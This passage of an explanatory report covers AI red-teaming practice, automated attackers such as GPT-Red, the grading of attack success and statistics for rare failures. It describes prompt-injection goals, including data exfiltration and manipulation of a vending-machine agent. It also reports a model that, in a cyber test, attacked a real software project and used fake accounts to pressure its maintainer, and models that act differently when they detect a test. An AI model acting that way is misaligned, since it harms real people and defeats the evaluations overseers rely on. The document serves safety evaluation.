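Bullwinkel and colleagues base the eighth lesson partly on the theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. They recommend *break-fix cycles*, repeated rounds of attack and repair like the two in the invoice exercise. Microsoft used these cycles on its Phi-3 language models.

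These lessons are one team's judgement of its own work, illustrated with five cases that it chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many flaws the team found, or how many turned up only after release, so it's hard to tell how effective its methods were. The advice to test the whole product still seems sound, because the video component shows what a test of the model alone would miss. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them.

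### Outside testers at OpenAI

A company's staff know its product well, but they may share the company's assumptions and have a stake in the product's release. OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues list four reasons for doing so: to discover new risks, look for ways around existing safeguards, obtain specialist knowledge and get a more independent assessment.

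OpenAI can draw on individual experts, academic groups and specialist firms to red-team its models, and some organisations also run public contests with prizes. The mix of testers depends on the product. For GPT-4, a language model, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it cared more about misleading images and how the model depicted different groups of people. Scientists tested how well the o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments.

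The version of a model that testers can access affects what they can find. An early version without safeguards can reveal the model's underlying abilities, but it is harder to use and may behave quite differently from the product. A version with some safeguards shows whether the model refuses harmful requests. A version with nearly all of them behaves more like the product, though it may still lack the monitoring the company applies to real users. Testers can examine the complete system only after release, when the public is also using it.

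OpenAI also gives testers instructions, which can be open-ended or limited to particular risks. Testers usually record the prompt, the model's answer, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for the severity rating. OpenAI's staff then have to decide which findings break an existing policy and whether the others call for a new one. For DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' own, which gave them a larger test that they could easily repeat.

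Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming has limits. Findings can go out of date when the model changes. Campaigns take time and money that smaller organisations may not have. Testers may suffer from reading disturbing material, so they need fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. A successful attack can help criminals if it leaks, and testers with early access may gain an advantage over competitors in research or business. As models improve, testers need more expertise to recognise a dangerous answer.

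I would add nothing to this list about cost, but independence deserves more doubt.

OpenAI chooses the testers, sets their access and decides which findings break its policies. Outsiders may notice things that employees would miss, but they can only test what OpenAI lets them access. Ahmad and colleagues themselves want outsiders to set thresholds for acceptable risk. Whether testers can delay a release is a separate question.

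### What counts as a successful attack

In the invoice exercise, a program could check whether a bank account had changed. It is harder for testers to decide whether an attack succeeded when the failure is a harmful piece of text. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) showed in *What Counts as Attack Success?* how much the result depends on who or what decides.

In a review of 76 research papers on red-teaming, only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to whatever model did the grading.

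Wan and colleagues then applied eight common grading methods to the same set of answers. They used one attack to put 520 harmful requests to each of two older open-weight models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and collected 1,040 answers. One of the researchers labelled every answer by hand, following written rules, and counted 4.2% of Llama-2's answers and 5.0% of Llama-3's as successful attacks. The automatic graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the method and the model.

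All eight methods rejected 918 of the answers and accepted 10. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers the researcher labelled as successes. So overall agreement was high mainly because most attacks had plainly failed.

Graders disagreed in some cases because they had different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two graders flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. A method that only looks for refusal phrases would count any joke as a success if the model hadn't declined the request. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model complied with the request from whether the result could hurt anyone, two questions that graders tend to mix.

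Other disagreements were plain mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. It missed 35 of the 48 answers that the researcher had labelled as successes and flagged 45 others. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, it put the overall success rate at 5.6%, close to the researcher's 4.6%, and a developer who compared only the totals would think that the tool worked well.

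The choice of grader could also reverse a comparison. The moderation tool made Llama-3 look more vulnerable than Llama-2, at 7.7% against 3.5%. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%, although that gap could be due to chance. The human labels showed little difference between the models. The success rate also depended on the passing mark. With one judge model, which scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

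The graders agreed more about large differences. Wan and colleagues also tried a far more effective attack, and every grader ranked it well above the first. One person produced the human labels, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. But the graders' disagreement with one another doesn't depend on those labels, and it is large enough to make a gap of two or three points between models unconvincing.

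Success rates also depend on what testers count. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, entrants could try an attack, see the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

The number of tries allowed can matter even more. An attack that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.98^100). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 entrants attacked 22 models. For a selected subset of those attacks, the success rate approached 100% on most models within ten tries.

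Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing attack success rates to comparing medical treatments. If more of a new treatment's patients were alive after two years than an old treatment's were after three, that would not show the new treatment was better. Likewise, two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers pursued the same kinds of goal under the same conditions, and defined success and counted tries in the same way. The graders also have to apply that definition accurately.

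### GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models

People can write only so many attacks, so developers also use models to generate them. In the usual setup, described in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), one model attacks a target model and a third judges whether the attack worked. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that creates a separate grading rule for each goal, because no single grader could cover everything an attacker might want. By December 2025, OpenAI was using automated red-teaming to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

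In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red (OpenAI, 2026). A technical paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), also titled *GPT-Red*, explains how it works. The team started with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it by *self-play*, in which an attacker and its opponents improve by competing with each other.

Each round begins with an ordinary task for a defending model, such as answering a question using search results. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outsider, and can alter one search result. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the results. When it submits a final version, automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender then does the task with the altered search result.

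GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and finishes the original task. If it were rewarded only for resisting, it could succeed by refusing to do anything. As the defenders learn to resist one method, GPT-Red has to find another.

When the team trained an attacker against only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses produced more varied ones. This is the largest safety training run that any company has documented, and it used about as much computing power as the later stages of training for the team's recent GPT-5 models.

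OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The target was GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%.

Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as one of average attack success rates. If the human figure averages over entrants of very different skill, it understates what the best of them could do. They also warn that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it wouldn't try.

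In a second trial, GPT-Red attacked a working product, an AI agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to those responsible, and tests of new safeguards followed. This is good evidence that GPT-Red's skills carry over to systems it wasn't trained on, though few real attackers would have such a close copy to practise on.

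### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. The best-known result is that GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's *direct* prompt injections, or about one in 2,000. A direct injection arrives in a message to the model and tries to override the developer's instructions. The fraudster in the invoice exercise would use an *indirect* one, hidden in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The results for GPT-5.6 vary widely with the test:

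| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the competition scenarios | Under 4% |
| Indirect injections in the hardest held-out tests | From 11% to almost 50% |
| Indirect injections that people wrote for the 2025 competition | None |

The improvement is large on every test. For example, attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning had succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. But the 0.05% figure would be a poor guide for the invoice company, which has to worry about indirect injections. The zero in the last row is also limited evidence of robustness, because people wrote that fixed set of attacks to defeat older models.

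GPT-Red generated the training data and much of the test data. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. This is a harder test than a random split, but neither half includes attacks that GPT-Red would never generate. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by excluding some datasets and all coding tasks from training. GPT-5.6 had not been trained on the attacks in those tests, but they still came from GPT-Red.

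A model can also become harder to attack by becoming less useful. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and its tendency to refuse legitimate requests, and reports that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected. But Wallace and colleagues name the test for needless refusals without giving its results, so readers can't judge how large any loss was.

All of these results come from OpenAI's report on its own system. The company built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, which is sensible but prevents other researchers from repeating the experiments. The improvement is credible because it appears in many tests, including attacks written by people, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

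### What people and automated testers each do better

GPT-Red is strong evidence that software can invent attacks. An early version discovered the attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, which were new to OpenAI's team, although other researchers found them at about the same time. But people had given GPT-Red its goals, so it found a new way to cause a harm that someone had already named. The testers who heard GPT-4o copy a user's voice, by contrast, found a problem that nobody had asked them to look for.

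The same difference appears in Microsoft's work on chatbots and distressed users. Its testers held long conversations posing as people who were grieving or thinking of self-harm, and worked with experts in psychology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. A program could produce thousands of such conversations, but a person would still have to decide which replies might hurt someone in that state. Bullwinkel and colleagues found judge models unreliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

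Human testers have blind spots too. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of red-team prompts. The researchers concluded that practitioners' ideas of risk often lead them to overlook who is using a model, in what setting and how long the conversation lasts. Most such collections are in English. Automating attacks from one of these collections would repeat its gaps on a larger scale.

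Automated testers also have known technical gaps. GPT-Red had less training in attacks that use images or build up over several messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) reports that human testers still find problems it misses. Because GPT-Red began as a GPT-5.5 model and trained against other OpenAI models, it may also share some of their blind spots, though nobody has published a measurement of this.

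Few downstream developers could afford to train a model like GPT-Red, but they may not need to. In OpenAI's comparison, ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write an attack without trying it out. It did much better once it could test drafts on the target and revise them. A developer can let an off-the-shelf model do the same, as long as the supplier's terms allow it and the tests run on a copy that can't affect real customers.

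*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* proposes deciding, for each stage, whether to automate it, have AI assist a person or leave it to people. At the invoice company, an accounts clerk who has dealt with fraud before is most likely to ask what happens if the phone number on file is false. A program can then try that idea in 500 wordings overnight, and the clerk can read the few that worked.

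## What it shows when red-teaming finds nothing

The invoice company's old attacks failed after the fix because the model could no longer change account numbers. Most clean results are harder to interpret. Suppose the company also sends the model 520 emails that try to extract other suppliers' bank details, and it never reveals any. The model may be completely resistant to such emails, or it may fail on an average of one in 300. With that failure rate, it would still get through all 520 without a failure about 18% of the time.

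### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Testers can use this to find the failure rates that would make a clean result very unlikely, usually a chance of 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate when n attempts produce no failures.

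For 520 trials the bound is 0.58%, or about one in 170. At that rate, a model would fail about 58,000 times if customers later made ten million similar requests. The true number could also be zero, since the bound is only the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with finding no failures in the trials.

Developers could publish the rule-of-three bound whenever they report that a test found nothing. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model trained not to scheme. By the rule of three, the model might still misgrade in up to 0.11% of runs.

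### How far a clean result should change the odds

A developer deciding on a release often has two possibilities in mind, such as a risky model that fails 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one that fails half as often. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between them. By Bayes' theorem, the developer multiplies the earlier odds by the probability of the result if the model is risky, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For a clean result, that gives

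odds after = odds before × [(1 − p_risky) / (1 − p_acceptable)]^n

With 520 prompts, the risky model would pass 59.4% of the time (0.999^520) and the acceptable one 77.1% of the time (0.9995^520), a ratio of 0.77. A developer who began by thinking the model was equally likely to be risky or acceptable should now put the chance that it is risky at about 44%, down from 50%, so 520 safe answers are almost no evidence that the model is acceptable.

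The same clean result is much stronger evidence about common failures. If the risky rate is 1% and the acceptable rate 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the chance that the model is risky falls from 50% to about 7%. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 attempts, so seeing no failures would be surprising. At 0.1%, the expected number of failures is only about 0.5.

Kaur calls it *false certification* when red-teaming finds no failures in a model whose failure rate is unacceptable. The table gives the number of independent prompts needed to keep that risk below 5%, and the number needed to shift the odds by a given factor when the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

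| Risky failure rate | False certification below 5% | Odds shift tenfold | Odds shift a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Kaur examined eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven are big enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the failure rate is 1%, but none is big enough when the rate is 0.1%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless, and argues that developers should state which failure rates a benchmark can address.

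Which column to use depends on what is at stake. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the developer should want the odds that it is safe to rise a hundredfold before release. If the developer is more confident of its safety at the start, a smaller rise would be enough.

A single failure can even count in a model's favour. In the 1% example, a risky model should fail about five times in 520 attempts and an acceptable one between two and three times, so one failure points towards the acceptable model. When failures are rare enough, one failure points towards the risky model instead, and below a rate of about 0.13% it is stronger evidence than a clean result. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of it, a possibility that no number of clean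 results can rule out.

### Tests that an unsafe model would fail

A clean result is informative only if an unsafe model would probably have failed the same test. An attack's success rate, which developers often use to judge it, doesn't by itself show whether the attack separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for red-team campaigns that all break 90% of unsafe models.

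| Unsafe models broken | Acceptable models broken | Effect of one clean campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Odds of "unsafe" fall by a factor of 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Odds fall by a factor of 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | No change |

In the last row, a model survives the campaign only by luck, and an acceptable model is no more likely to survive than an unsafe one. This could happen if the grader counts harmless jokes as successful attacks. Five clean campaigns like the one in the middle row would together shift the odds less than a single clean campaign like the one in the top row. GPT-Red did far better against GPT-5.1 than against GPT-5.6, and for the same reason, that difference is more informative than its 84% success rate against GPT-5.1 alone.

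A test that separates the two kinds of model well also needs fewer trials. A fixed benchmark comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to match one campaign from the top row. A campaign counts as a single trial even if an expert sends 100 messages, because messages based on earlier replies are not independent. A second trial requires another tester, or at least a fresh start that uses nothing learned in the first.

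Developers can measure how often a campaign breaks unsafe models by running it on a model with a known flaw, which researchers call a *positive control*. The invoice company already has one, the version that could edit bank accounts, and could give it to five new testers without telling them about the flaw. If four of them find it, a clean report from similar testers on the new version is good evidence that it lacks this kind of flaw. If only one does, the company learns that its testers usually miss this kind of flaw. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. How often a campaign breaks acceptable models is harder to measure, because somebody first has to know that a model is acceptable.

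### An older limit from aircraft software

Aircraft control engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Engineers who tested ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

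Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether *reliability growth models* could offer a shortcut. Software usually becomes more reliable as programmers fix its bugs, and these models predict the next failure rate from earlier ones. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs in its first version to 0.08% in its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. The last bug alone would take around 22 billion test cases to find. Even for a slow system that handles one input a minute, finding it would take 42 years with tests running a thousand times faster than normal use. Running several versions side by side didn't solve the problem, because showing that their failures were independent enough would also require measuring extremely rare events.

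Part of this argument doesn't apply to language models. A developer can run thousands of copies at once and test ten million prompts, as long as there is a reliable way to grade the answers. Most products also don't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. But even if ten million independent prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in ten million, which is 300 failures a day for a service that handles a billion requests daily.

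If a company can't tolerate a failure at all, removing the model's ability to cause it, as the invoice company did with account numbers, is therefore better than adding prompts.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A developer who can't remove the ability may be able to forecast the failure from near misses. Most tests record only whether an answer was harmful, so two prompts that both produced a refusal look equally safe, even though one might produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

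Repeating prompts many times can reveal differences between models that a few tries miss. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared models on about 90 safety prompts. Models that scored similarly after three tries per prompt could have substantially different failure rates when the same prompts were run many more times, at settings that made the answers more varied.

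Researchers led by Anthropic turned such repetition into a forecast. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts and estimate each one's elicitation probability, either by collecting many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer from the model's own word-by-word probabilities.
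2. Keep the ten highest values, since the most effective prompts usually create most of the risk.
3. Fit a trend to those ten values and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

The trend is a straight line after a change of scale. For an elicitation probability p, the researchers calculate a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the highest score should rise by roughly the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Equivalently, −ln p should shrink by the same factor each time.

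Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the most effective one works 1% of the time and the tenth most effective works 0.1% of the time. The tenth is about as effective as the best of 100 prompts would be, so the developer has two points on the line. If p is the rate at which a prompt works, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 for the best of 100 to 4.61 for the best of 1,000. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 3.07 for the best of 10,000 and 2.05 for the best of 100,000, so those prompts should work about 4.6% and 13% of the time. A test that tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have found nothing.

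Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against up to 90,000 further prompts. With tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the forecast for the most effective prompt came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten highest. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

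They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer during a deployment, which can be high even if each prompt rarely produces one. If 100,000 prompts are each sent once, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Developers who look only for prompts that reliably produce harmful answers would miss this risk.

These forecasts depend heavily on ten values, so an unusual sample can distort them. Jones and colleagues tested them only up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the original sample, and forecasts for billions of prompts hold only if the line stays straight. They also drew the original sample and the test prompts from the same source. A forecast based on last month's customer emails is little help in predicting how the model will respond to an attacker who studies its replies and invents a new kind of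 prompt.

### Measuring a failure where it is common

In October 2026, Reichherzer and colleagues published a way to estimate a rare failure by first making it common. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model trained further to write safer code. The model completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens. The running time of a plain comparison can help an attacker guess the secret, so the safe version always takes the same time. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failures before or after the safety training, so they can't show whether the training helped.

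Safety training changes the probability of each possible next word or symbol. The method, called ALE, calculates that change and applies it in reverse, going beyond the original model until failures become frequent. It then measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's to find a point where the failure rate is still rising steadily, before it starts to level off near 100%. This step requires no grading. A checker then grades 1,024 outputs.

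In the example, 124 of those outputs failed, or about 12.1%. ALE uses the probabilities of the words in these failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate was changing at that point, then extends a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the real model. The real model was 5.5 steps away, where one step is the size of the original training's effect. If each step back cut the failure rate to a quarter, the estimate would be 12.1% divided by 4^5.5, or about six failures in 100,000.

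Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts from much larger samples, and 37 were within a factor of three of the count. The two worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. The results cover one model and short pieces of code. To make these estimates, a developer also needs the model's word-by-word probabilities from before and after safety training, which many downstream developers can't get from their suppliers.

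*Importance sampling* estimates how often a model fails by sampling from an altered version that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. If the altered model produces a certain failure 1,000 times as often as the real one, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested this method on events as rare as one in a billion, which they chose because they could work out the true probabilities independently. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

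The correction goes wrong if the altered model rarely produces the kind of failure that the real model does. On one of ALE's harder coding tasks, none of the real model's failures appeared in the altered sample, and importance sampling gave an estimate nearly 80 times too low. Extending the line gave an estimate about 30% too high.

ALE and importance sampling estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt, while Jones and colleagues estimate how risk grows as more prompts arrive. A developer needs both to estimate the total number of failures. Yang and colleagues point out that red-teaming alone provides neither, because finding a prompt that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

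### Trials that aren't independent, and users who aren't testers

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but the prompts in a test often come in families. Before the invoice company's fix, all six successful attacks used two of its ten cover stories. Twenty versions of one story are clearly worth less than 20 different stories. Statisticians adjust for this with an *effective sample size*:

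effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. For 520 prompts in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the effective size is about 153, and the upper bound rises from 0.58% to roughly 2%. For 200 attempts in families of 20 with a correlation of 0.3, it is only about 30, which puts the bound near 10%. Kaur treats this substitution as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

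Developers can also confuse the share of prompts that lead to harmful answers with the share of answers that are harmful. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model that gave five answers to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts (1.2%) led to at least one harmful answer. But users receive answers, and nobody can calculate what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful because the report gives only the number of prompts that led to one.

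An even larger sample wouldn't help if real users send prompts unlike the ones tested. Kaur compared two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and only 0.057 against the real questions. This gap doesn't make the benchmarks bad, since their designers wanted them to resemble attacks and most of the real questions were ordinary. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for checking how realistic the benchmarks are.

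The invoice company might test its model with 520 emails in English and find no failures. If a fifth of the emails from its suppliers are in Polish and the model fails on 3% of those, the overall failure rate is at least 0.6%. Testing more English emails would not reveal the failures in Polish. Drawing test cases from real past conversations, as T-Tech did, reduces this problem for ordinary users, but not for attackers who adapt.

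### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests in normal use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.2%, and it has about a 35% chance of producing no failures on 520 prompts. If that happened, testers using the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.58%, but its rate in normal use is more than three times that.

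The clearest recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, with real internet access and the models' cyber safeguards turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10, out of 43 runs it was given, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

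In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They recreated the situation without internet access and added facts to the model's summary of its earlier work, such as that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 of these additions, the model continued the attack in every run they observed, although when they asked it separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. So a developer can't find out how a model will act just by asking it.

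The institute then built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
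| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on this question.

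A model can also look worse than it is when it recognises a simulation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results were fabricated, so it might behave better where it believed the consequences were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 made a similar claim about a real person.

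Developers can search a model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed a test and report those runs separately, but a model may recognise a test without its reasoning showing it. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible behaviour test in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a behaviour test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the rate of recognition during the runs is unknown.

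## Verifying information: claims, citations and data

Red-teaming tests how a model behaves, but it can't establish whether a particular sentence in a report is true. Someone has to trace the sentence to its source. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, write that each reference implies that "a verifiable source exists and supports the claims being made". The checker has to confirm both, and also whether the claim is correct, because a real source that supports it can still be wrong.

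### Existence, support and truth

Some references cite work that nobody wrote. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, reprint two references from one published paper. The first credits a real researcher with a study of beginners' programming mistakes, but no study with that title exists. The second has the title of a real 2023 paper about Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but lists three people who didn't write it. One of their names looks like a garbled version of a well-known scholar's. A program that searches only for titles would catch the first reference but miss the error in the second.

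A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* found that 70% of the citations to a 2020 paper on folic acid in food were inaccurate. Twenty-one papers misreported its findings or stated the opposite. This is an extreme case, since the error rate for citations to 19 other papers from the same laboratory was 12.3%.

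A source can also fully support a claim yet be worthless as evidence because it is fabricated. Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated research articles. Systematic reviews combine the results of earlier studies, and *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identifies 17 that each cited at least three paper mill articles. A US federal rule cited one of these reviews when it added uterine cancer to the health conditions linked to the World Trade Center attacks. The rule may still be right, because other evidence could support it, just as a claim with an invented citation may still be true.

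A database lookup can often show whether a cited source exists. A person or a model has to read the source to find out whether it supports the claim it is cited for, and establishing that the claim is true may take a new experiment.

### Checking a text one claim at a time

Most sentences in a model's answer have no footnote, so developers need a way to check the text itself. The usual procedure has three steps:

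1. Split the text into single claims that make sense on their own.
2. Retrieve evidence for each claim from outside the model.
3. Label each claim supported, contradicted or not settled.

Suppose a model writes this about an American engineer: "Vannevar Bush, an engineer born in Everett, Massachusetts, studied at Tufts. He headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development during the First World War and wrote his reports before breakfast." A checker with a good encyclopedia entry might produce this table:

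| Claim | Evidence in the entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bush was an engineer | Describes him as an engineer | Supported |
| Bush was born in Everett, Massachusetts | Gives the same birthplace | Supported |
| Bush studied at Tufts | Lists his degrees from Tufts | Supported |
| Bush headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development | Names him as its director | Supported |
| Bush headed it during the First World War | Dates its creation to 1941 | Contradicted |
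| Bush wrote his reports before breakfast | Nothing | Not settled |

The table shows the writer what to fix and how much the score depends on unsettled claims. The passage scores 67% if they count against it (4 of 6) and 80% if they are left out (4 of 5).

Long texts need this treatment because small error rates add up. A report with 40 claims, each 98% likely to be right, contains fewer than one error on average. But if the errors are independent, all 40 claims are right only 45% of the time (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). Raising that to 95% would require each claim to be right about 99.9% of the time. In practice, errors often cluster, as when one misread date makes four sentences wrong. At the same error rate, clustering leaves more reports free of errors but puts more errors in each of the others.

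The same effect appears within single sentences. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. About 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were, because a sentence usually contains several claims.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) traces how researchers have had to refine the step that splits text into claims. FActScore, an early method, worked only on biographies. Its successor, SAFE, covered other subjects and replaced vague words such as "he" with names, but its filter for irrelevant claims also removed many that were worth checking. VeriScore uses the surrounding sentences as context and extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence.

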